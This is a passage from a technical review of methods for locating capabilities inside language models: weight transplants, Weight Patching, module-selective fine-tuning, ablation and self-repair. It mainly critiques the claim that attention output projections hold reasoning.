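The reverse test can also miss parts that matter. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain why for activations in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and the same reasoning applies to weights. If a behaviour needs both part A and part B, restoring only one has no effect, but disabling either one does. If either part is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but disabling one has no effect because the other takes over. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore recommends combining the two kinds of test.

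*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* gives an example of the second case. Copying six layers from a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B into its general-purpose parent raised the parent's score on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%, closing about two thirds of the gap between the models. Replacing those layers in the medical model with the parent's raised its score by 0.9 points. The medically trained layers carried competence that the parent could use, but the medical model did not need them to maintain its score. Someone who ran only the first experiment might have concluded that medical knowledge resides in those layers.

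Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, swapped output projections in both directions between Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek's distilled version of it. Shao and Wu had measured weight differences in this pair but reported no transplant for it. Song, Wang and colleagues tested the resulting models on GSM8K, whose school-level word problems are much easier than AIME problems.

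Song and colleagues first swapped one layer's output projection at a time:

- Putting a distilled projection into the base model gave slight gains in the middle layers.
- Putting a base projection into the distilled model lowered accuracy by up to 0.06. The losses came in early and middle layers, while later layers were comparatively stable.

No single layer's o_proj held much of the ability, and the small effects were spread over a good part of the network. The o_proj modules could still be important as a whole, through many small contributions.

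They then swapped layers cumulatively. As the base model received more distilled layers, its accuracy rose steadily. When base layers replaced distilled ones, the distilled model's accuracy fell by up to 0.4 after only the first few replacements, then gradually settled at the base model's level. Even at the largest single-layer loss, it would take seven layers to add up to 0.4, so if "the first few" means fewer than seven, the layers must interact.

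Song and colleagues conclude that early and middle layers are crucial for transferring what was learned through distillation and that later layers matter less. The single-layer swaps give this some support, but the cumulative swaps are harder to interpret because their results depend on the order. In the two-channel example, all the improvement appears at the second step, so it is attributed to whichever of the value and output projections is moved second. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the same effect in automated searches, which discard whichever of two jointly needed parts they try first.

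The paper is also unclear about what was swapped in the cumulative runs. It introduces them as swaps of the output projection but describes the results as replacing layers. If whole layers were replaced, the distilled model was bound to end up at the base model's level. If only the output projections were replaced, restoring the old ones would have cancelled the benefit of distillation, which would be good evidence that the distilled model in this pair needs its trained o_proj. Even then, it wouldn't show that reasoning resides there, because Song and colleagues didn't swap the other modules for comparison, and restoring the old MLPs might have done just as much harm.

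### Weight Patching

These experiments move large pieces of a model and measure only the final answer. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moves much smaller pieces and measures a signal inside the model. It studies instruction following, such as obeying a request to write everything in capitals, using pairs of models that consist of a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

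The pieces are single attention heads and single MLP neurons. For a neuron, they copy all its weights in the gate, up and down matrices. For a head, they copy its slices of the query and output projections. They leave out keys and values because several heads may share them, so a copy would affect more than one head. Write $\theta^A$ for the base model's weights, $\theta^B$ for the tuned model's, and $\Theta(S)$ for all the weights belonging to a set of pieces $S$. The replacement operator builds a hybrid weight by weight:

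$$\theta^{S}_p = \begin{cases} \theta^{B}_p & \text{if } p \in \Theta(S) \\ \theta^{A}_p & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is an ordinary transplant on a finer scale. The measurement is what differs. One neuron rarely changes a whole answer, so Sun and colleagues look for a direction in the residual stream that represents the instruction:

1. They run the tuned model on many prompts with the instruction and on the same prompts without it, and average the difference between the residual stream vectors at a fixed position. They do this for each layer.
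2. They add each layer's average difference to the base model's stream and see how well it then follows the instruction. The layer that works best supplies the reference direction.
3. For any model $M$ and input $x$, they define $F(M, x)$ as the similarity between the model's vector at that layer and the reference direction.

The restoration score of a piece $c$ is the share of the gap between the two models that its weights close, averaged over inputs:

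$$E(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{F(M_{A}^{c \leftarrow B}, x) - F(M_A, x)}{F(M_B, x) - F(M_A, x)}\right]$$

If the base model scores 0.2, the tuned model 0.7 and the hybrid 0.3, the restoration score is 0.2. A score of 0 means the piece did nothing, and 1 means it recovered the whole signal.

**The approximation.** A model has hundreds of thousands of neurons, and testing each one exactly is slow. For the 13-billion-parameter model, it took about 20 days. Sun and colleagues therefore estimate the top line of the fraction from the slope of $F$ at the base model:

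$$F(M_{A}^{c \leftarrow B}, x) - F(M_A, x) \approx \sum_{p \in \Theta(c)} \big(\theta^B_p - \theta^A_p\big)\, \frac{\partial F(M_A, x)}{\partial \theta_p}$$

One gradient calculation gives the slopes for all weights at once, which cuts the 20 days to 28 seconds. The estimate found about two thirds of the 20 heads that the exact method ranked highest. Of the top 1,000 neurons, it found 80% in the 3B model, 53% in the 8B model and 49% in the 13B model.

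Some of the loss is predictable, because a slope misses interactions. In the two-channel example, the slope with respect to $v_2$ is $o_2$, which is zero in the base model, and the slope with respect to $o_2$ is $v_2$, also zero. The approximation therefore predicts no change when both projections move, but the true change is 1. An exact test of a neuron moves all its weights together, so it captures interactions among them that the approximation misses.

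The main purpose of transplanting weights is to separate parts that originate a signal from parts that pass it on. For comparison, Sun and colleagues also patch activations, which means running both models on the same input and overwriting one part's activation in the base model with the tuned model's. Suppose part 1 multiplies its input by $a$, and part 2 multiplies the result by $b$. The base model has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, and tuning changes only $a$, to 1. Overwriting part 2's activation restores the full output, so part 2 looks important. Copying part 2's weights into the base model does nothing, because tuning never changed them. Copying part 1's weights restores the full output, which correctly identifies part 1 as the source.

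However, a low score under Weight Patching doesn't prove that a part only passes a signal on. Suppose tuning also raises $b$ to 2, doubling the final output. Copying part 2's weights into the base model still has no effect, because part 1 sends it no signal to double. Part 2's restoration score is therefore zero, even though half the tuned model's output depends on the change in its weights.

On the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while Weight Patching picked out neurons in early layers. The two lists overlapped little. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged instruction following, but copying the same heads into the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons mattered in both tests. Sun and colleagues infer that early neurons produce the instruction signal, middle heads collect and route it, and later neurons turn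 it into text.

They also traced which neurons' weight changes best supported the top 20 heads. On average, around 35% of these neurons were also on the Weight Patching list. This fits their account, but some of the overlap comes from the method, since both rankings multiply the same weight changes by closely related gradients.

No single early neuron accounted for the behaviour, but disabling a fairly small set could make it collapse abruptly, so the neurons interact even at this scale. Neurons found for one instruction usually restored that instruction best. Copying the top 5% of heads and neurons into base models recovered a substantial part of instruction following overall, and selecting them with Weight Patching worked better than selecting them with the activation-based method.

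Sun and colleagues say that their method explains a difference between two models and can't break down a single model. What counts as a source also depends on how finely the model is divided, so an "originating" neuron isn't necessarily the ultimate origin. They studied six kinds of instruction because the reference direction was too weak to be reliable for the others in their benchmark, and they say that the method still needs to be validated for other abilities. They ran the exact test on neurons in only a limited number of cases, so most of the neuron rankings rely on the approximation.

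The o_proj question remains open because the method's head test always moves the query and output slices together. Applying the method to reasoning would also require a direction that captures the ability at one layer and position. Such a direction is plausible for the instruction "write in capitals", but a competition solution runs to thousands of tokens and may need different things at different points.

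## Does training one module alone show where a capability lives?

Selective training avoids the mismatch that can spoil a transplant, because the module stays in the base model and training fits it to the frozen weights around it. Shao and Wu turned to this test when transplanting o_proj stopped helping at 7B parameters. They assume that if a model reasons well after fine-tuning only o_proj and the normalisation weights, o_proj is crucial for reasoning in large models too.

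### Training o_proj on 1,000 solutions

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its 14B sibling on 1,000 worked solutions for five passes, varying which weights could change between runs. In every run, they trained the normalisation weights, the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors) and the output head (the final matrix that scores possible next tokens), because training failed to converge with the embeddings and head frozen. They tested the models on AIME 2024, MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions).

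| Weights trained | AIME, 32B | MATH-500, 32B | GPQA, 32B | AIME, 14B | MATH-500, 14B | GPQA, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.836 | 0.485 | 0.133 | 0.810 | 0.449 |
| Embeddings and head | 0.200 | 0.756 | 0.444 | 0.133 | 0.722 | 0.414 |
| These plus o_proj | 0.367 | 0.890 | 0.520 | 0.266 | 0.848 | 0.485 |
| These plus all attention projections | 0.300 | 0.886 | 0.525 | 0.233 | 0.854 | 0.490 |
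| All | 0.367 | 0.906 | 0.591 | 0.266 | 0.872 | 0.530 |

Training only the embeddings and head made both models worse at MATH-500 and GPQA, so the gains in the next row came from letting o_proj change as well. These gains are also better supported than the transplant result. On MATH-500, the 32B model with a trained o_proj solved 445 problems and the untrained model solved 418, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.01, treating the two sets of attempts as independent).

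Whether training o_proj alone matches full training depends on the benchmark. On AIME the two tie at both 14B and 32B. On GPQA, training o_proj improved the 32B model only a third as much as full training did, with final scores of 0.520 and 0.591. That gap is 14 questions and could be chance (p ≈ 0.16), but full training was also ahead on MATH-500 at 32B, and on both GPQA and MATH-500 at 14B.

Shao and Wu see signs of overfitting in the loss curves from training the whole model, and suspect that the large MLP was memorising the training set. The curves for the o_proj runs were smoother, which they take as a sign that the model was learning to reason. But the models trained in full did at least as well as the o_proj models on every benchmark, so any memorising doesn't seem to have hurt them.

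The main problem is that neither the first version of the paper nor the NeurIPS version includes a run that trains only the MLP, or only the query matrices, which are exactly as large as o_proj. The run that trains all the attention projections shows that the other three add little once o_proj can change, but training those three without o_proj might have worked just as well.

### MLP-only and attention-only training

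Other researchers have compared modules, mostly with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it, called an adapter:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ has only $r$ rows, where $r$ is the adapter's rank. The rank determines the number of trainable parameters.

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) has the best-matched comparison of attention-only and MLP-only training. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention adapters of rank 256 and MLP adapters of rank 128 have about the same number of parameters (0.25 and 0.24 billion), and the researchers tuned the learning rate for each condition. Attention-only training did clearly worse, and adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no benefit. MLP-only training also did better in a mixture-of-experts model (which sends each token through a few of many MLPs), in supervised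 training on reasoning examples, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The MLP-only runs did not train the attention matrix o_proj, so they should have failed if training could add reasoning only through that matrix.

The experiment closest to Shao and Wu's is in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025). Ward et al. started from the same 32B model and trained on a later version of the same 1,000-example dataset, but used rank-1 adapters on all seven module types. The adapters recovered 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Ward et al. then switched off one group of adapters at a time.

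| Adapters left on | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.834 | 0.490 |
| Attention (including o_proj) | 0.133 | 0.844 | 0.505 |
| MLP | 0.367 | 0.900 | 0.515 |
| All | 0.500 | 0.910 | 0.581 |

Most of the gain on MATH-500 remained when the attention adapters were removed, but little remained when the MLP adapters were removed. This is weaker evidence that the capability sits in the MLP than it appears, because the two groups were trained together. The attention adapters may rely on corrections made in the MLP, and might have learned something more useful if trained alone. The MLP adapters also had three times as many parameters. A rank-1 adapter has one parameter for each row and each column of its matrix, which in this model adds up to 98,304 per block in the MLP and 32,768 in attention.

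The ranking of modules also changes with the task:

- In *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026), MLP-only adapters came within a point of the full set on average. Adapters on the query, key and value matrices alone did far worse on several tasks, scoring 45% on a set of school science questions where the full set scored 94%.
- *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026), which is about combining models by adding their weight differences, has the opposite ranking. Attention-only adapters beat MLP-only ones by roughly 5 to 6 points.
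- *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (2026) does test o_proj alone at equal size, with 349 million adapter parameters in every condition, though the aim was faster text generation. Spreading the parameters over all seven module types worked best.

*Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) shows where the inference from training to location can lead. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one adapter on the down projection of the second block averaged 63.0 over seven benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Adapters on every attention matrix averaged 60.2, and adapters on every MLP matrix 60.1. By Shao and Wu's reasoning, all these abilities would live in a single early MLP matrix. (One o_proj adapter, in the twelfth block, averaged 55.8, but the researchers included it as an example of a place that their selection score ranked low.)

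### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, pushed the number of trained parameters much lower. Their method, TinyLoRA, works like this:

1. Split each weight matrix into its singular directions, which are the input and output directions that describe it most compactly, and keep the strongest two. This gives frozen matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$.
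2. Draw a few small random matrices $P_1, \dots, P_u$ and freeze those too.
3. Train only a short vector $v$, whose entries set how much of each random matrix goes into a mixture $R$. The mixture determines the change to the weight matrix:

$$R = v_1 P_1 + \dots + v_u P_u, \qquad \Delta W = U\,\Sigma\,R\,V^{\top}$$

4. Let many matrices share the same $v$. If all of them share it, the whole model can have a single trained parameter.

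The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K's school-level word problems.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning on harder problems raised the same model's AIME 2024 score from 3.3% to 16.0%, while full training raised it to 20.0%. The test has 30 problems, so these scores correspond to about one, five and six correct answers.

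The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, far too little to hold methods for solving word problems, so nearly everything the trained model needs must already have been in the base model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was there and only the style had to change, for instance towards longer answers. Some of the GSM8K gain may be even more superficial. The same untrained model scores 88.2% in the paper's other evaluation, so the 76% may partly reflect the first setup's prompt format or answer parsing.

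Each of the 13 numbers alters many matrices at once, so they don't correspond to 13 places in the model. Sharing values among nearby modules of the same type worked less well than sharing them among modules at a similar depth, whatever their type, so module type didn't turn out to be a natural unit for sharing.

How small the change can be depends on the model and the training method. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, the method Shao and Wu used, has to fit every token of the example solutions and worked best with at least a million parameters. The 26-byte argument therefore doesn't directly apply to the o_proj test. For supervised fine-tuning, the nearest evidence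 is Ward and colleagues' adapter, which has about 8.4 million parameters, one two-hundredth as many as o_proj.

### Eliciting and storing

Training can store a new capability in the weights or elicit one the model already has. A rise in benchmark scores looks the same in both cases.

Suppose that a frozen part of a model can already solve word problems step by step, but the model uses this skill only if a signal $s = a + b + c$ reaches 1. Three other modules supply $a$, $b$ and $c$. In the base model each value is 0.3, so the signal is 0.9 and the model answers without working through the steps. Raising any one value to 0.4 switches the skill on. Three experiments that each trained a different one of these modules would therefore place the skill in three different modules. None would identify the frozen part that solves the problems, because it never needed training.

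A trained module can learn something new while still relying on abilities stored elsewhere in the model. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a small theoretical transformer that has to carry out a long chain of operations. Its frozen MLP can already perform any single operation, and training changes only the attention layer, which learns to fetch the right operation at each step. Crediting the attention layer with the whole skill would therefore overlook the MLP.

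Some evidence suggests that mathematical reasoning in full-size models depends on structure from pretraining. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, removed layers from base, instruction-tuned, distilled and reinforcement-trained models. The same layers were critical for mathematics in all of them. This fits the view that fine-tuning elicits an existing capability, but because the study removed whole layers, it doesn't show which module fine-tuning acts on.

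Training probably does more than elicit abilities the model already had. When Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its AIME score rose from 13.3% to 26.7% with 392 trained parameters, to 30.0% with about 100,000, and to 40.0% with full training. The extra trainable parameters seem to have helped, though these differences are noisy because the test has only 30 problems.

One way to test where a model can store information is to train it on information it can't already have. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) comes close to this by testing adapters on questions about long documents, in some runs without the document in the prompt. Attention-only adapters were consistently the weakest, and MLP-only adapters did about as well as adapters on all modules. Even this only shows where information can be stored when training is limited to certain modules,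 and full training might store it elsewhere.

### Randomly chosen weights

If many parts of a model can elicit the same skill, randomly chosen weights should too. Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, tested this with reinforcement learning on small Qwen2.5 models. They trained a random 1% of the weights in every matrix, froze the rest, and repeated this with 20 different draws. Nearly all the draws matched or beat full training on mathematics and on a list-sorting task. Any two draws shared only about 0.5% of their combined weights, as expected by chance, so no particular 1% of the weights can be essential.

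Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on how many weights are trainable, not on which ones. Their controls suggest a narrower conclusion, that it helps to spread the trainable weights over the network, because training the same number of weights in only the first or only the last layer did worse than training a random draw. Each random draw also included 1% of o_proj, so testing Shao and Wu's claim would require draws that leave o_proj out. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and performance collapsed once the trainable share fell below about 0.01%.

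*The Path Not Taken* (2025) also indicates that the choice of weights to train makes some difference. It compared reinforcement learning on several subsets of the weights, including a random one. The run that followed full training most closely used a subset chosen from properties of the base model's weights, favouring small weights and those outside the matrices' dominant directions.

An older experiment left o_proj out. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, trained randomly chosen weights in only the query and value matrices of Meta's OPT models, with 1,000 examples per task. In the 13B model, training a number of weights equal to 0.1% of the model gave an average score of 75.83 over 11 language tasks, compared with 75.82 for full fine-tuning. Training only modules that nobody claims are special can therefore nearly match full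 fine-tuning, though these tasks are much easier than competition mathematics, so the result doesn't settle anything about reasoning.

Sparse training worked this well only at unusually high learning rates, and Adewuyi and colleagues also had to raise theirs. Shao and Wu used one learning rate for every run and expect that, with tuning, training o_proj alone could match full training. They may well be right, but a query-only or MLP-only run would need the same tuning before anyone could call it worse.

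Kowsher, Polat and colleagues (2025), in *SliceFine*, offer an explanation for why so many choices of what to train work. They argue that a pretrained network's vectors already separate the answers to many tasks along a few directions, so training almost any wide enough slice of a weight matrix can make use of those directions. Their theorem assumes that every slice overlaps with these directions, which is much of what needs explaining, though they do find that different slices of a matrix have similar spectra. They also predict that unfamiliar tasks need larger slices, and their experiments support this.

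### Enough to adapt, or needed?

All of these experiments test whether training one part of a model is enough. Freezing that part and training everything else tests whether it is needed. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* did this with groups of layers. Freezing the late layers during reinforcement learning removed much of the improvement, while freezing the early ones gave better results than training the whole model. Shao and Wu did not try freezing only o_proj. If a model learned to reason just as well that way, o_proj would be only one of several places where training works.

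A defender of selective training can reply that a developer who wants a model that reasons only needs the training to work, and doesn't need to know whether it stored the skill or elicited it. The o_proj run completed about 3.5 times as many training steps per second as full training and used less memory. Training only carefully chosen parts of a model can even improve results. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026), adapting about 30% of the layers of a 3B model gave an average of 62.7% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.5% for adapting all the layers at the same rank.

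This is a good argument for selective training, but training o_proj still has to be compared with other lightweight methods. Shao and Wu's 32B run trained 3.2 billion weights, including the embeddings and head. Ward and colleagues trained 8.4 million, and their model's AIME score rose from 0.233 to 0.500, though their test setup differed from Shao and Wu's.

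## What does disabling a part show, and is it the same for every task?

Selective training shows what a part can contribute if it changes. Ablation tests whether a finished model needs the part. Shao and Wu disabled parts in three ways:

- They set all of a module's weights to zero, which usually makes its output zero.
- They re-initialised a module, overwriting its weights with random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02. The module then adds noise to the residual stream, and later blocks can amplify it.
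- They removed whole blocks. The stream carries the vectors past the gap, so the next block still receives input of roughly the right kind.

They wanted to know which modules conversation depends on. They graded outputs on four levels: nonsense (I), normal sentences that don't fit the task (II), sensible text that fits but fails on difficult problems (III), and mostly correct reasoning (IV). They disabled modules only in blocks 5 to 30 of Qwen2.5-32B, 26 of its 64 blocks. Damage to early or late blocks consistently gave level I, and disabling modules across a wider range often reduced every output to level I, which would have hidden any differences between modules. The grades come from the single conversation mentioned earlier.

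| Part disabled in blocks 5 to 30 | Set to zero | Re-initialised |
|---|---|---|
| q_proj or k_proj | I | I |
| v_proj | III | II |
| o_proj | III | III |
| gate_proj, up_proj or down_proj | I | I |

Removing the blocks altogether also gave level I. Shao and Wu conclude that o_proj appears unimportant for conversation, that v_proj plays a minor role, and that the other five modules matter.

### Seven zeroing runs, three models

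The formulas for a transformer block show that several of these runs tested the same thing. If $W_V$ is zero, every head's result is zero and $W_O$ has nothing to pass on. If $W_O$ is zero, it passes on nothing, whatever the heads computed. Either way, attention adds nothing to the stream:

$$W_V = 0 \;\text{ or }\; W_O = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad y_i = x_i$$

The two ablated models give identical outputs, so their grades had to match, and zeroing can't distinguish o_proj from v_proj. The three MLP matrices are just as inseparable, because a zero in any of them makes the whole MLP's output zero. (For the gate matrix, this holds because Qwen2.5's nonlinearity maps zero to zero.) Zeroing the query or key matrix makes every comparison between positions come out as zero, so each head spreads its attention evenly:

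$$W_Q = 0 \;\text{ or }\; W_K = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{i}$$

The seven runs therefore produced only three different models. One had no attention in blocks 5 to 30, one had no MLPs in those blocks, and in the third every head gave equal weight to every position it could attend to.

The third model probably produced nonsense because averaging adds a blend of the whole text to the residual stream, which later blocks never received in training. Its failure doesn't show that conversation needs the query and key matrices, since the model without attention could still converse even though those matrices have no effect in it.

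The test shows only that one conversation stayed sensible without attention in 26 middle blocks. In the model as a whole, o_proj must matter for conversation, because if it were zero in all 64 blocks, no information could pass between positions and the model would have to choose each token knowing only the one before it.

Re-initialisation does separate the two modules, with level III for o_proj and level II for v_proj. But this difference depends on how the model divides its scale between them. Multiplying every value matrix by 10 and dividing every output matrix by 10 would leave the model's function unchanged. Noise from a random value matrix would then be ten times weaker, because it would reach the stream through a smaller output matrix, while noise from a random output matrix would be ten times stronger, because that matrix would receive larger values, so the two modules could easily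 swap levels.

Shao and Wu report no reasoning score after any of these ablations, which they ran on the base model of their pair rather than the version that DeepSeek trained to reason. Their conjecture of a division of labour therefore rests on ablations tested only on conversation.

### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long had to infer what a brain region does from patients who have lost it. Their standard design is the double dissociation, in which two injuries impair different abilities and each must spare the ability that the other impairs. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the classic example of damage to Broca's area, which impairs producing speech, and damage to Wernicke's area, which impairs understanding it.

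The second injury is there to rule out the possibility that one task is simply harder than the other. Suppose that disabling any large part of a model lowers its general quality from 10 to 7, and that conversation requires a quality of 5 while competition mathematics requires 8. Whichever part the researcher disables, mathematics fails and conversation survives, so every part appears to be where reasoning happens. If disabling some part made conversation fail but left mathematics intact, difficulty alone could not explain the result.

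For the division of labour, the design needs four results:

| Disabled part | Reasoning | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| o_proj | must collapse; not measured | survived |
| MLP | must survive; not measured | collapsed |

The second row has a practical problem because a model that can only produce nonsense will fail any test that requires a written solution, even if the computations behind the reasoning are intact. The reasoning test would have to avoid long answers, for instance by checking only whether the correct answer is the model's most likely next token. The experiment would also need many prompts, the reasoning model instead of its base, and a matched control such as q_proj.

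*Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports a result like the first row for the model Falcon-H1. Removing attention from the middle third of its layers reduced its GSM8K score to zero, while its scores on the other four benchmarks stayed between 0.225 and 0.555. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) comes closer to the full design, using attention heads. It identifies one set of heads for retrieving information and another for recalling knowledge, masks each set, and tests both abilities. With the recall heads masked, Llama-3.1-8B answered 75% of retrieval questions correctly but only 38% of recall questions. Masking each set mainly harmed that set's own function. As a control, the paper also masks equal numbers of random heads.

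Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that a system has separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a long line of work in which double dissociations arise in distributed networks with no separable parts. In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) warn that results can also depend on how researchers inflict the damage. They replicated a small network that names animals and artefacts. With one set of training items, cutting connections harmed naming in general, while adding noise to the weights harmed animal names more. With an earlier set of items, cutting connections harmed artefact names more. The apparent specialisation came from statistical differences between the items, such as how many features each kind had. In a second network, which performed sequences of actions, four of five kinds of damage had equivalent effects, so the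 method doesn't always matter, but researchers have to check whether it does.

### Failing for general reasons

A damaged model can fail a test without having lost the ability the test is meant to measure. The simplest check is to disable something irrelevant and compare the results. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for attention heads with supposed roles in logic problems. In Qwen3 models, disabling those heads lowered accuracy much more than disabling other heads did. Mistral got sharply worse in both cases, so the experiment gives little evidence about location in that model.

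*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) also used random controls, and it bears directly on o_proj. It removes part of the structure of chosen weight matrices in Llama-3.1-8B and averages the damage over five reasoning tasks:

| Matrices changed | Mean reasoning damage | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 19.5 | 0.10 |
| MLP | 15.3 | 0.14 |
| Value and output | 11.6 | 0.08 |
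| Matched random matrices | 2.0 | 0.05 |

Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, hardly changed. All three groups mattered far more to reasoning than the control did, and the group containing o_proj mattered least of the three. The amounts removed differed across groups, so this order is not a fair ranking. Still, these results are poor support for a single reasoning module, at least in this model.

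Removing a layer can sharply lower a model's score on a reasoning benchmark without damaging its reasoning. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. Some removals caused sharp drops on GSM8K while the text stayed largely fluent, which could be mistaken for evidence that those layers handle reasoning. They then gave the models 200 small sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of each answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama badly damaged performance on these sums too. A model that can't subtract will fail word problems even if it plans the steps correctly. Similarly, removing layer 23 of Qwen caused many more unbalanced parentheses in code, which would make a program fail even if its logic was right.

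The opposite mistake is to conclude from a model's remaining score that it still has the ability. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026), Microsoft's phi-4 still scored 44.6% on a logic benchmark after heads identified as important for reasoning were disabled. Most of that score came from guessing, as the model wrote an incorrect chain of reasoning in the usual format and then picked an answer. Someone informally checking whether the text looked sensible could easily miss this.

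### Self-repair

Other parts of a model can also compensate for a disabled part, making an important part look dispensable. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, using prompts that ask for facts. When they disabled an attention layer that promoted the correct word, a later attention layer often promoted it more strongly. Some late MLPs that normally lower the leading word's score also lowered it less. For attention layers in the middle of the network, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues warn that a small ablation effect doesn't show that a part is unimportant.

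Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single heads across several model families and ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and varied a great deal from one token to the next. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation alone. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up everything that is left. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes it divides by before and after the ablation, and the head contributed $d$ to a word's total score $\ell$, then

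$$\text{change in score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell \;-\; \frac{S}{S'}\,d$$

Suppose a word has a score of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5. If the stream shrinks just enough to make $S/S' = 1.02$, the score falls by $0.51 - 0.30 = 0.21$. More than half of the head's contribution is hidden, even though no other part behaves differently.

A backup can also go undetected until the parts it backs up are disabled. GPT-2 small, an old 124-million-parameter model, has three heads that help it complete sentences like "John gave a drink to" with the right name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that disabling all three reduces the right name's lead over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Disabling both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of disabling each alone. They prove that measuring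 each part in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing. To find backups, they disable the main group first and then look for parts that have become more harmful to disable.

More recently, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of what looks like repair comes from parts that always oppose an important signal, in proportion to its strength. Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the correct answer's score and a later part always subtracts 40% of that, leaving a net contribution of 3. Disabling the neuron also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5, and the later part seems to have responded to the damage. In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 later parts they tested fitted a straight-line relation of this kind, and 52 of those worked against the signal. They studied one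 task at a single token, so it's unclear how far the account extends to long answers.

Their analysis also shows why zero is a strange value to choose. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 6 for true statements and 4 for false ones, so that 5 is neutral. Setting it to 0 signals "false" five times as strongly as a real false statement does, rather than removing the signal. Zeroing a whole MLP does something like this to thousands of neurons at once. This is another reason to doubt that the nonsense in Shao and Wu's test shows what MLPs are for.

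The model could still hold a conversation with o_proj disabled in 26 of its 64 blocks, but attention kept working in the other 38. Those 38 may have compensated for the disabled ones, and a test that disables only the 26 can't rule this out.

### Likelihood or generated answers

The discussion so far has not considered how models are scored. Song and colleagues, whose swaps of output projections were described earlier, also removed layers one at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They scored the models in three ways on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The first method takes the listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, and a related one scores the likelihood of the answer's text. The third lets the model write until it gives an answer.

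With both likelihood methods, only the earliest layers seemed to matter. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deep layers also reduced performance substantially. The models and questions were the same, so a researcher's conclusion about which layers support exam ability would have depended on the scoring method.

One reason for the difference is that errors accumulate in generated text. If the damage causes a fatal mistake at 0.5% of tokens, the probability that a 200-token answer has no fatal mistake is $0.995^{200} \approx 0.37$. In likelihood scoring, the model only ranks answers it is given, so small errors often don't affect the result.

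In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed half of the weights in Qwen3-8B, chosen by a standard compression method, and examined the questions that the intact model could answer both by choosing an answer and by writing one. For 39% of these questions in Swahili and 12% in English, the damaged model could still choose the answer but no longer wrote it. In these cases the answer's first token had typically dropped from first place to third or fourth in the model's ranking. Across languages, accuracy when the model always took its top token fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions answered correctly at least once in ten random attempts only fell from 57.0% to 56.3%. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the Swahili loss from 23.5 points to 5.5. Whether the zeroed weights appear to have held these answers therefore depends on how the model is tested.

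### Different tasks, different layers

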